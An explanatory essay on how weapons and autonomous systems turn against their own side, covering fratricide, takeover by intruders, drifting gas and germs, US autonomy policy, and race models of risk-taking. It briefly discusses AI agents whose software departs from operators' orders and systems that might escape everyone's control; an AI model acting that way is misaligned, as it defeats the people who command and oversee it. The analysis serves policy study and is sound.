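# Keeping weapons and autonomous systems from being turned against their own side

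## What it means to control a weapon

Controlling a weapon means deciding what it attacks and making sure it attacks that and nothing else. Armies have long struggled to make sure of this. Wind can carry poison gas back over the troops who released it, and gunners sometimes shell their own infantry. Radio links and software add to the problem, because a weapon may accept radio commands from an unauthorized sender, and its software may make it do something nobody ordered.

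Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Most uncrewed weapons (armed vehicles or munitions with no person aboard) still need a continuous link to a human operator. An enemy can cut that link, so both armies are handing more of the operator's work to software.

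A weapon can harm its own side, meaning the forces, allies and population of the state or group that fields it, in four ways:

- Its effects spread back. The weapon strikes where its owner sent it, and then gas, germs, fallout or malicious code travels on to the owner's people.
- It mistakes friends for enemies. The owner still commands the weapon, but it attacks the wrong people. Soldiers call this fratricide, or friendly fire.
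- Someone else gains command of it. In a takeover, an unauthorised party acquires the power to give the weapon commands, and the weapon may then work flawlessly for that party.
- Its own software departs from its orders. No outsider is giving commands and the sensors are working, yet the system does something other than what its operators told it to do. The worry attaches mostly to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools.

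The causes need different remedies. A better radio cipher does not help against wind, and a system that perfectly distinguishes friend from foe would work as well for an intruder who took control of it as for its owner.

### One engagement, step by step

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper separates the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to reach them, and describes that system as running in a loop of sensing its surroundings, deciding and intervening. For a weapon, it helps to add an order before these three steps and a report after them, making five steps in all.

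Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

Control begins with the order. The commander approves a strike on that formation, and someone turns the decision into a target description that the drones can use. Every later step is compromised if that description is careless, or if an intruder who can reach the channel that carries it substitutes a forged one. A genuine order can also become outdated, for example when it is no longer clear whether a lone tank under the trees still belongs to the formation. According to Just Security, a swarm that went looking for that tank would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind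 the strike, and it would be unclear how to hold the commander responsible if the result were unlawful.

Next, the drones have to sense their surroundings, using satellite signals to find their way and cameras to look for tanks. An enemy can jam the satellite signal by drowning it out, or spoof it by replacing it with a false one that the receiver accepts, so that the swarm searches the wrong valley. A dummy tank may fool the cameras. Chin and colleagues also list more ordinary causes, such as coarse sensors and information that arrives late, as with the brigade's own picture, which was already 20 minutes old.

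Software then compares the sensor data with the description and chooses what to hit. This step, target choice, can fail even when every sensor works. If the description amounts to "tanks in this area" and friendly tanks have since moved in, they fit it as well as the enemy's do. Chin and colleagues count rigidity among the ways decision-making fails, along with corrupted processing and paralysis.

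An attack can fail by missing or by hitting at the wrong time. A drone that dives two minutes late may strike a position that friendly infantry have just taken. A person who notices the mistake needs a way to stop the dive, which many munitions lack.

In the last step, the swarm reports back. If the link is down, the brigade cannot tell a hit from a miss or an enemy tank from a friendly one, and the same fault carries over to the next target. Weapons programmes do this more slowly, by monitoring how a system behaves over months of use. The US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials who were building military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of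 more than 300, some of them at an early stage, are too few to show how common this is.

Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without anything else gaining it. This applies well to weapons. If a jammer strands the swarm over an empty field, the brigade has lost control of the swarm even though the jammer can't command it.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

US policy sorts weapons by what the human does at the third step, choosing the target. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, sets out this policy. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, but none was publicly known by early December.

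The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", where "engage" means attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may also find, track and rank candidate targets, time the shot and home in, but the operator decides which targets to hit. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon falls between the two. It selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable.

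The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to a common shorthand. The human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class or type of target, such as one model of tank. This leaves open whether a formation that has broken up is still the same group, and so whether the swarm in the example is still semi-autonomous or has become autonomous in mid-flight.

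Real weapons also move between categories. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends against missiles and aircraft, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can handle. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups, but the company's chief executive says an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. The facts about the Turkish Kargu-2 are disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating forces, while the manufacturer maintains that a person carries out its strikes. Accounts of Russia's V2U also differ. Just Security relays reports that it can find, choose and attack targets without an operator, whereas CSIS judges that nobody has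 yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, though Russia has come closest.

To reduce confusion, researchers at the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University, recommend stating which functions of a system are autonomous and within what limits. Analysts at CSIS instead want to widen the definition of a weapon to include software that assigns targets to many drones, since the decision to strike is increasingly made there. The two proposals are reasonably compatible, and both draw attention away from the aircraft itself.

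The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every attack. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, describes that supposed rule as a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Congressional Research Service explains that such judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not mean manual control of it. A commander who authorises a missile and an operator who launches it have both exercised judgment, even if nobody can call the missile back.

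Officials themselves blur the difference between monitoring an AI and being in the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in June 2026 a Pentagon official was asked about a revised targeting doctrine under which AI would initiate actions while humans monitor it. The official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

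### What makes control fail

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), called for weapons robust enough to minimize failures that might lead to "unintended engagements" or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. The two phrases correspond to mistaken attack and takeover, the second and third of the four ways.

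The same document contains a list of causes, which the 2023 version repeats almost word for word. Several need no enemy:

- Human error covers the operator who types the wrong coordinates.
- In a failure of human-machine interaction, operator and machine may each do their part, but a confusing display leaves the operator believing that the weapon is in a different mode.
- A malfunction is a part that breaks.
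- Communications degrade through distance, terrain or weather as well as through hostile action.
- With a coding error, the program runs exactly as its author wrote it, and the author wrote the wrong thing.

The remaining causes are mostly enemy actions. A cyber attack targets the weapon's software or the networks it relies on. Supply chain infiltration happens earlier, in a factory or a software update, so the weapon has already been tampered with when its owner receives it. Jamming and spoofing interfere with signals, and decoys mislead whatever is searching for the target. The last two causes listed, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, could together cover almost anything.

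An intruder who breaks into a weapon's software, or forges commands that the weapon accepts, can direct it, but someone with a jammer or dummy tanks can only make it less useful to its owner. The 2012 wording about losing control "to" somebody fits the intruder. In 2023 the Department of Defense wrote instead of unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which, read naturally, also covers someone with a jammer.

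The 2023 text also explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a force could reach by never firing. Every later argument about locks and limits involves this trade-off, because a weapon that refuses to fire too readily also endangers the people relying on it.

Two of the four ways fit the list badly. The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended function, but a gas cloud that drifts back over the side that released it has still functioned as its makers intended. Malicious code that spreads back to its makers is outside the directive, which does not apply to cyberspace capabilities. No item on the list clearly describes software that departs from its orders when nobody has tampered with it and the code has no ordinary bug. The definition of failure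 is broad enough to include that case, but it was hardly what the drafters had in mind in 2012.

### Four properties that come apart

The later vocabulary of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closer. The memorandum orders a new directive and requires all AI in national security use to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, sees no dramatic break with earlier policy in it. He told Breaking Defense, for its article *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, that the emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability was right.

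The definitions are short:

| Property | Meaning in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and its outcomes, and to take corrective action when needed |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives |
| Reliability | The ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robustness | The ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions |

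A system can have any one of these and lack another. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, launched where radio doesn't work. It is steerable because its designers shaped what it looks for, but it is not controllable because nobody can overrule it after launch. A drone would be controllable but poorly steerable if its recognition software kept marking tractors as tanks, however often engineers retrained it, and an operator watching the video called off each dive in time. Its safety would depend entirely on the operator's attention.

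A remotely steered drone can be reliable without being robust. It may fly perfectly on every clear day with a good signal, but CSIS notes that most such systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when an enemy, a hill or distance cuts the link. Robustness without reliability is less familiar, but one example would be a shell whose fuse fails one time in ten, whether in frost, mud or desert heat.

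None of the four definitions specifies who does the steering and correcting. A drone taken over by an intruder can still be reliable, robust, steerable and, for the intruder, controllable. Chin and colleagues observe that control is always relative to somebody. The White House addresses who has control separately, in a clause meant to keep companies and adversaries from disabling or altering AI that the forces depend on.

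### The owner's control and lawful control

A weapon is under control if it does what its owner wants, even if what the owner wants is unlawful. If a commander orders a guided missile strike on a working hospital that no enemy is using for military purposes, and the missile hits the exact window it was aimed at, the commander had full control of the missile but committed a crime. An owner can also lose control of a weapon without breaking the law, as when a jammed drone crashes in an empty field.

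One paragraph of the directive governs how engineers design the weapon, and another requires the people who authorise, direct or operate it to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The legal duty rests on those people, and they still have to meet it when the weapon follows orders.

The owner's control of a weapon and legal control partly overlap. The Department of Defense counts collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow as an unintended engagement. A commander who cannot direct a weapon can also hardly direct it lawfully, so the owner's control is close to a precondition for legal control, though far from sufficient.

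Diplomats mostly argue about the legal and ethical kind of control. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, lists the competing phrases. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025, Britain's policy speaks of "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles ask for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The United States has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because, as Horowitz puts it, the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet. A government could adopt the strictest of these standards in good faith and still lose a drone to a forged radio signal. Good encryption and careful testing could keep weapons fully under a government's command even if it rejected all of the standards.

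## The argument that a weapon must be controllable to be worth having

A government that cared nothing for law or treaties would still have a reason to want control of its weapons. The argument runs:

1. Governments use force for a purpose, such as stopping an invasion.
2. A weapon that may strike its owner can defeat that purpose, because the damage may exceed anything the weapon could win.
3. An enemy who learns that a weapon can turn on its owner will look for ways to make it do so.
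4. Commanders therefore have reasons of their own, apart from law and ethics, to refuse weapons they cannot control.

The standard example is biological weapons, which can infect the people who release them. But the conclusion is too strong. Every weapon has some chance of harming the side that uses it, and armies still use artillery even though shells sometimes fall short. The premises support only a limit on how large that chance can be.

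### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose a weapon brings its owner a gain B if it works and a loss C if it turns on them, and that it turns with probability q. Going without the weapon brings neither gain nor loss. The expected value of fielding it is (1 − q)B − qC, which is above zero only if

q < B/(B + C).

If the benefit B when a weapon works is 10 and the harm C when it turns on its owner is 990, the weapon is worth having only if it turns on its owner less than 1% of the time (10/1,000). A weapon that works 98 times in 100 and turns on its owner the other two is therefore not worth having.

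Rivalry changes the sum. If a rival is going to field the weapon anyway, abstaining has a cost D, because the abstaining side must face the rival's weapon without one of its own. Fielding now pays if (1 − q)B − qC is greater than −D, which gives

q < (B + D)/(B + C).

With D at 90, the limit rises to 100/1,000, or 10%. The state will accept ten times the risk because its alternative has become worse, even though the weapon is no safer. If D is as large as C, the limit reaches 100% and the state will field the weapon however unreliable it is.

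Most militaries probably feel some of this pressure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes an inherent interest in at least not falling behind competitors. The pressure is uneven, though. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that nuclear states will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers is consistent with this argument, since Moscow sees its conventional forces as inferior.

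The value of q also depends on the enemy. Suppose a weapon has a 0.5% chance of turning on its owner by accident, and an enemy's attempt to turn it would succeed 2% of the time. The weapon passes the 1% test unless the enemy tries, which raises q to about 2.5%. The enemy will try if the expected gain is worth the effort, and the gain is larger the more damage the weapon can do to its owner. So q tends to be higher when C is high.

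Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, contrasts military machines with civilian ones such as nuclear power plants. Everyone running a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas an army operates its machines against people who want them to fail. He expects adversaries to have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons on friendly forces, through malicious code or by exploiting predictable behaviour. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, adds that a defender usually has the better opportunity to do this because it can shape the ground on which an attacker's machines must operate.

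Control can lower C as well as q. Scharre measures risk partly by damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. If an operator can stop the weapon after its first wrong shots, so that C falls from 990 to 90, the limit without a rival rises from 1% to 10%, and a fairly unreliable weapon becomes worth having. The operator may also slow the weapon down, but even if that halves B to 5, the limit is still about 5%.

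### Racing against a rival

So far the rival's behaviour has been treated as fixed, but in a race each side may take more risk because the other does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They meant the model to also apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from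 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as disaster. As μ grows, the result of the race depends more on capability and less on who takes the fewest precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams raises the chance of disaster, 1 − μ/(en), because each team is less likely to win and so risks less by cutting safety.

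If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader sets s at that limit, so a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

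With μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, more teams and more enmity never reduce the danger, and the danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that an ignorant team lacks. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a larger field is rarely weak.

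How much of this carries over to weapons depends on who suffers the disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every competitor a payoff of 0 in a disaster, so all of them suffer equally. A swarm that attacks its own brigade hurts one side and helps the other. If a rival's system would expose a state to the same chance q of the same loss C, abstaining does not avoid the loss, so the term qC appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, however big C is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work: players race as if there were no risk of catastrophe. When only the owner suffers, qC stays on one side and the risk still deters the owner. Race models therefore probably overstate how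 reckless states will be with a weapon whose failures harm its owner. They fit better where a system might escape everyone's control.

The model is also static, with each team choosing once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each advancing a technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has advanced, and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built. If its rival stands still, a firm gains from continuing only while its profits grow proportionally faster than the disaster rate. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium continues past the point where this gain ends, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If firms find out too slowly, racing forever can become self-sustaining, and disaster is then certain.

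If each firm thinks the other will probably never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either race or stop at once. Faster detection doesn't always help, since it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. These results are consistent with the earlier model's warning about information, because knowing how close a rival is encourages risk, but knowing that it has stopped makes stopping safer.

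D depends partly on a state's own choices and beliefs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that fields a risky system to avoid falling behind may bring about the competition it feared. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists, but warns that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. A government that overestimates D will accept too high a q even if its rival is doing nothing.

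### Why commanders want control

The case for trusting military self-interest is fairly strong. Horowitz argues that "militaries want their systems to work", and a system with large safety flaws does not work well. He adds that militaries like full control of their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction, and that the US military has been slow to adopt AI in critical systems partly because AI may be hard to validate. In 2016, while the B-21 bomber was in development, the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said he wanted a person aboard, particularly for nuclear missions.

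Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, took a similar position at a special forces conference in Tampa, Florida. AP reported in June 2026 that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people must first have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". His condition concerns q, and an autonomous weapon could meet it without a person approving each strike.

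Critics of autonomous weapons use the same reasoning. Rajan and Badman (2025) argue that AI weapons threaten military effectiveness when they perform unreliably in unfamiliar surroundings and erode human oversight. If they are right, an army should avoid such weapons on military grounds, even without considering human rights.

But armies sometimes field weapons that don't work. Russia sent its Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, to Syria, where by Kallenborn's account it struggled to spot enemies more than about 1.25 miles away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving. An army's interest in working weapons did not prevent this deployment, though it does give the army a reason to fix or withdraw such a vehicle afterwards. That is less reassuring for weapons whose first failure could do great harm.

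### Why speed pushes the other way

The wish to win is also a reason some give for loosening control. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to attack, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which has a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to that chapter, the speed of warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a claim about D, as defined above: a force that keeps people in every decision may lose to one that does not.

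The wording is conditional, and the chapter reads more like a forecast than an instruction. The Pentagon also warned against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and against treating automation as a replacement for human thinking. It called for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but did not supply them.

In *Letting Go of the Loop*, Heins (2018) argued that commanders must give up some control to keep their advantage. He was a US Air Force major writing as a student at the Naval War College and giving his personal views. He reasoned that if an enemy automates the decision to kill and acts faster than people can respond, the United States will have to do the same or lose the engagement. He also objected to the control link because an enemy can track, jam or hijack it.

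His objection to the link is the more awkward point for anyone who equates safety with human control. An operator who can halt a weapon lowers C, but the radio link they use may give an intruder a way in and so raise q. Removing the link closes that way in but leaves nobody able to stop the weapon. Which choice is safer depends on the weapon and the enemy.

Heins would replace the link with mission command, in which a superior explains a mission's purpose and trusts subordinates to act on it when they cannot ask. He suggests that engineers could train machines towards a commander's intent in a similar way, perhaps adding a receive-only antenna for an abort code. He accepts that no weapon will succeed unless its users are confident that it is "effective and controllable". He would begin with defensive systems, and he supports an international ban on offensive ones. So although he would give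 up the link, he still wants a good deal of control, most of it exercised before launch.

Militaries have already delegated some decisions to machines. Horowitz said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automated defences that can fire on incoming rockets or missiles without waiting for approval. Militaries delegate this decision because a missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot. These defences sit on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, with wired connections and people close enough to disable them by hand. For them, D is high and C is limited. A swarm hunting far behind enemy lines might offer the same speed, but nobody would be close enough to disable it by hand.

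It is unclear whether war will push armies beyond such cases. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether smaller wars could lead to the use of less controllable AI. It finds the idea plausible but highly conditional on how much safety measures reduce speed and capability, and on whether those losses outweigh armed forces' preference for reliable and predictable systems.

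China's public position has shifted as the threshold would predict. Heins reports that in 2016 China became the first UN Security Council member to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It later advocated their "responsible use" instead, which he attributes to not wanting to be at a disadvantage if rivals went ahead. China has been firmer on nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that these should stay under human control. However, these diplomatic positions are weak evidence of how Chinese officers weigh speed against control in their planning.

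### Who bears the loss, and who knows the odds

The threshold assumes that whoever gains B also suffers C. In practice an official may get the credit for fielding a weapon early, while soldiers, allies and civilians bear the loss if it fails. If B is 10, C is 990 and the people deciding feel only a tenth of C, they would accept a risk of up to 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%, although the country as a whole should accept no more than 1%.

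Neglect can also leave a weapon dangerous to its own side. Scharre quotes a US Defense Science Board task force that was puzzled why the Patriot air defence system's known difficulty in identifying friendly aircraft had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The US Army had a clear interest in not shooting down allied aircraft, but it also had other demands on its money and attention, and a general interest in safety does not determine which of them comes first. A ruler who fears his own generals might even see replacing officers with machines as an advantage. Horowitz lists AI's appeal to authoritarian regimes that want to centralise control among the factors that could affect nuclear risk.

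No one knows q precisely enough to use the formula. A tester needs about 300 independent trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. The trials must resemble the battlefield, and they cannot include attacks that the enemy has not yet invented. The chance of at least one failure also grows with use. A weapon with a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking a friend at each encounter has almost a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 encounters.

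Horowitz expects people to misjudge new technology in both directions. Early on, users tend to expect more than the technology can deliver and stop looking for errors, so they underestimate q. Later, after disappointments or accidents, they may distrust systems that have become good. He compares this distrust with the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. The first mistake seems more dangerous here, because an army that wrongly rejects a weapon can adopt it later, though it may lose battles in the meantime.

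### Soldiers also turn on their own side

Even a well-measured q means little without something to compare it with. One comparison is with human soldiers, whom armies still use even though some mutiny, defect or shoot their allies. Heins makes this comparison in defence of autonomous weapons, arguing that a country that sends people into action always risks one of them behaving unexpectedly.

The war in Afghanistan provides figures. Members of the Afghan security forces repeatedly attacked the foreign troops who were training and fighting alongside them, in what soldiers called green-on-blue attacks. Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012), a tally that its compilers updated until June 2017, lists 96 attacks from 2008 onwards and about 150 coalition deaths. The attacks rose to a peak in 2012 and then fell away:

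| Year | Attacks | Coalition deaths | Share of all coalition deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 16 | 2% |
| 2011 | 16 | 35 | 6% |
| 2012 | 44 | 61 | 15% |
| 2013 | 13 | 14 | 10% |
| 2014 | 4 | 4 | 6% |

The true number of attacks was higher, because the coalition generally did not report attacks that killed no one. According to West Point's Modern War Institute, insider attacks since 2007 have killed at least 157 NATO personnel and 557 members of the Afghan forces.

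The rise from 5 attacks to 44 in two years fits the premise that an enemy will exploit a weapon's disloyalty. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, said in August 2012 that his fighters had infiltrated the Afghan forces according to a plan, and announced a department to encourage defections. The Washington Times (2013) quoted a US Army officer who called insider attacks the Taliban's most effective tactical innovation of the war. He blamed the rapid growth of the Afghan army, which had made it hard to vet recruits. By his account, the coalition had accepted a higher q to build a large force quickly.

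It is less certain how much of the increase the Taliban caused. The Independent's *US military blames many Afghan insider attacks on personal causes* reflects the Pentagon's view in late 2012. A later Pentagon report, described by the Washington Free Beacon, found insurgent links in roughly half of that year's attacks, though in a third of those cases the attacker made contact with insurgents only afterwards. The coalition's commander had given two estimates of the Taliban's share within a few months, first about half and then about a quarter. Evidently, q is hard to measure for people as well, and a good record is only limited evidence. One man who killed two Americans in a suicide attack in October 2012 had worked for the Afghan intelligence service for eight years.

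The coalition kept its Afghan partners and tried to reduce the risk. It assigned armed guards, known as guardian angels, to watch over troops who worked with Afghans, ordered its troops to carry loaded weapons at all times, and adopted an eight-step vetting process for recruits. Attacks fell sharply in 2013, but foreign troops were also withdrawing, so the countermeasures may explain only part of the decline.

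The Afghan forces numbered in the hundreds of thousands, so even in 2012 far fewer than one member in a thousand attacked a coalition soldier. But an autonomous weapon with a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning on its owner could be more dangerous than a human ally with the same chance, because people mostly turn one at a time. The 44 attacks of 2012 killed fewer than two coalition members each on average, and one man's grievance did not instantly spread to everyone trained in the same class.

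When machines run the same software, engineers can correct them all at once, which Heins counts as an advantage, but one flaw or successful intrusion could also affect them all. Scharre calls the result mass fratricide. In a hypothetical force of 1,000 soldiers and 1,000 drones, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning on its own side and can kill two people if it does. If the soldiers turn independently and the drones only all together, the expected loss is two deaths for each group. The soldiers will usually cause a handful of deaths or none, while the drones will almost always cause none but once in a thousand times will cause 2,000.

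People can also resist being turned in some ways that machines can't. Scharre notes that a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as a trick, and can recognise that a set of target coordinates is his own base. But an insult or a bribe won't turn a machine. An army choosing between them has to compare how often each is likely to turn, how bad the worst failure could be, and how long it would take to stop.

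## Weapons whose effects come back on the user

A weapon's effects can come back on its owner because they drift too far, last too long or multiply. The main risk with gas is that it drifts, and with mines that they last too long. Contagious germs and self-spreading software can do all three.

### Gas at Loos

Germany began using chlorine gas on the Western Front in April 1915, and the British Army first used it on 25 September, at Loos in northern France. Douglas Haig, who commanded the attack, was short of artillery and counted on gas to make up for the shortage. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it spreads along the ground and sinks into trenches. British engineers had placed thousands of cylinders in their own front line and needed a steady wind to carry the gas to the German side.

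The wind that morning was weak and changeable. In the south the cloud reached the German trenches and helped the attack. Further north it hung between the lines or drifted back over British infantry waiting to advance. An officer in charge of the gas there wanted to hold it back, but his divisional commander ordered him to release it as planned. British gas injured more than 2,000 British soldiers. Very few of them died, and they were a small part of the roughly 59,000 British casualties in two weeks of fighting.

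The British Army kept using gas but delivered it differently. Gas shells, mortar bombs and, from 1917, the Livens projector, a crude mortar that threw drums of gas, all released the gas at the enemy's trenches instead of at British ones. Wind still mattered, but much less. The Hague agreements of 1899 and 1907 had banned gas shells, the more controllable method, but not cylinders.

German troops had the same trouble in April 1916 at Hulluch, a mile from Loos. They released gas over three days, and on the last day the wind carried it back over their own lines. They had about 1,500 gas casualties, based on incomplete data, compared with 1,260 for the British.

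### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

Wind can also spread germs, and people who catch a contagious disease carry it further. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, said that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He renounced biological weapons altogether, limited US work to defensive research such as immunisation, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks. For chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would never use them first. The difference makes sense if he was mainly worried about control, because a gas cloud eventually thins out.

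Control was only one reason for the decision, which followed what Nixon called the first thorough review of the subject at presidential level. His advisers doubted that germs were much use in battle, since victims take days to fall ill, and they thought nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, also argued that perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer countries threaten the United States. In the terms used earlier, the advisers thought that B, the gain from a working weapon, was small and that D, the loss from going without it, was close to zero, so even a low chance of disaster was too high.

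The word "uncontrollable" also overstates the danger from much of the US biological arsenal. Two of its main agents caused anthrax and tularaemia, which rarely or never spread from person to person, so an attack with them would resemble a gas attack with delayed effects.

In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, most of whom had been in a narrow strip downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992. The outbreak ended by itself because anthrax victims did not infect others. Smallpox, which the Soviet weapons programme also produced, might have kept spreading if it had leaked.

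The Soviet programme continued despite the American example and the accident. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, while secretly expanding its work. After the accident, it moved anthrax production to a plant in Kazakhstan.

The reason the two governments decided differently is not obvious. Both had nuclear weapons, so both could have managed without biological ones. Some Soviet officials suspected that the American renunciation was a trick, which would have made D look larger to them. Distance may also have reassured them, since they planned to use contagious agents against targets on another continent. Secrecy also meant that the people of Sverdlovsk were exposed to a risk they did not know about and could not object to. Governments cannot be relied on to give up a weapon just because it is hard to control.

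### Mines and duds

Mines stay in place and remain dangerous after the front has moved. So do duds, the bombs and shells that fail to explode on impact. In Vietnam, the enemy used both as a source of supply.

*Mines and Boobytraps* (1969), a US Marine Corps booklet, attributed 37.7% of Marine casualties in 1968 to mines and booby traps. It also reported that 90% of the material in these devices was American. The Viet Cong sent teams to collect duds after air strikes and artillery fire, and picked up ammunition and rubbish that US troops had left behind. Human Rights Watch's *Mine Warfare in Vietnam* also gives the 90% figure, but takes it from a Marine division's February 1969 order, so the two figures probably come from a single estimate.

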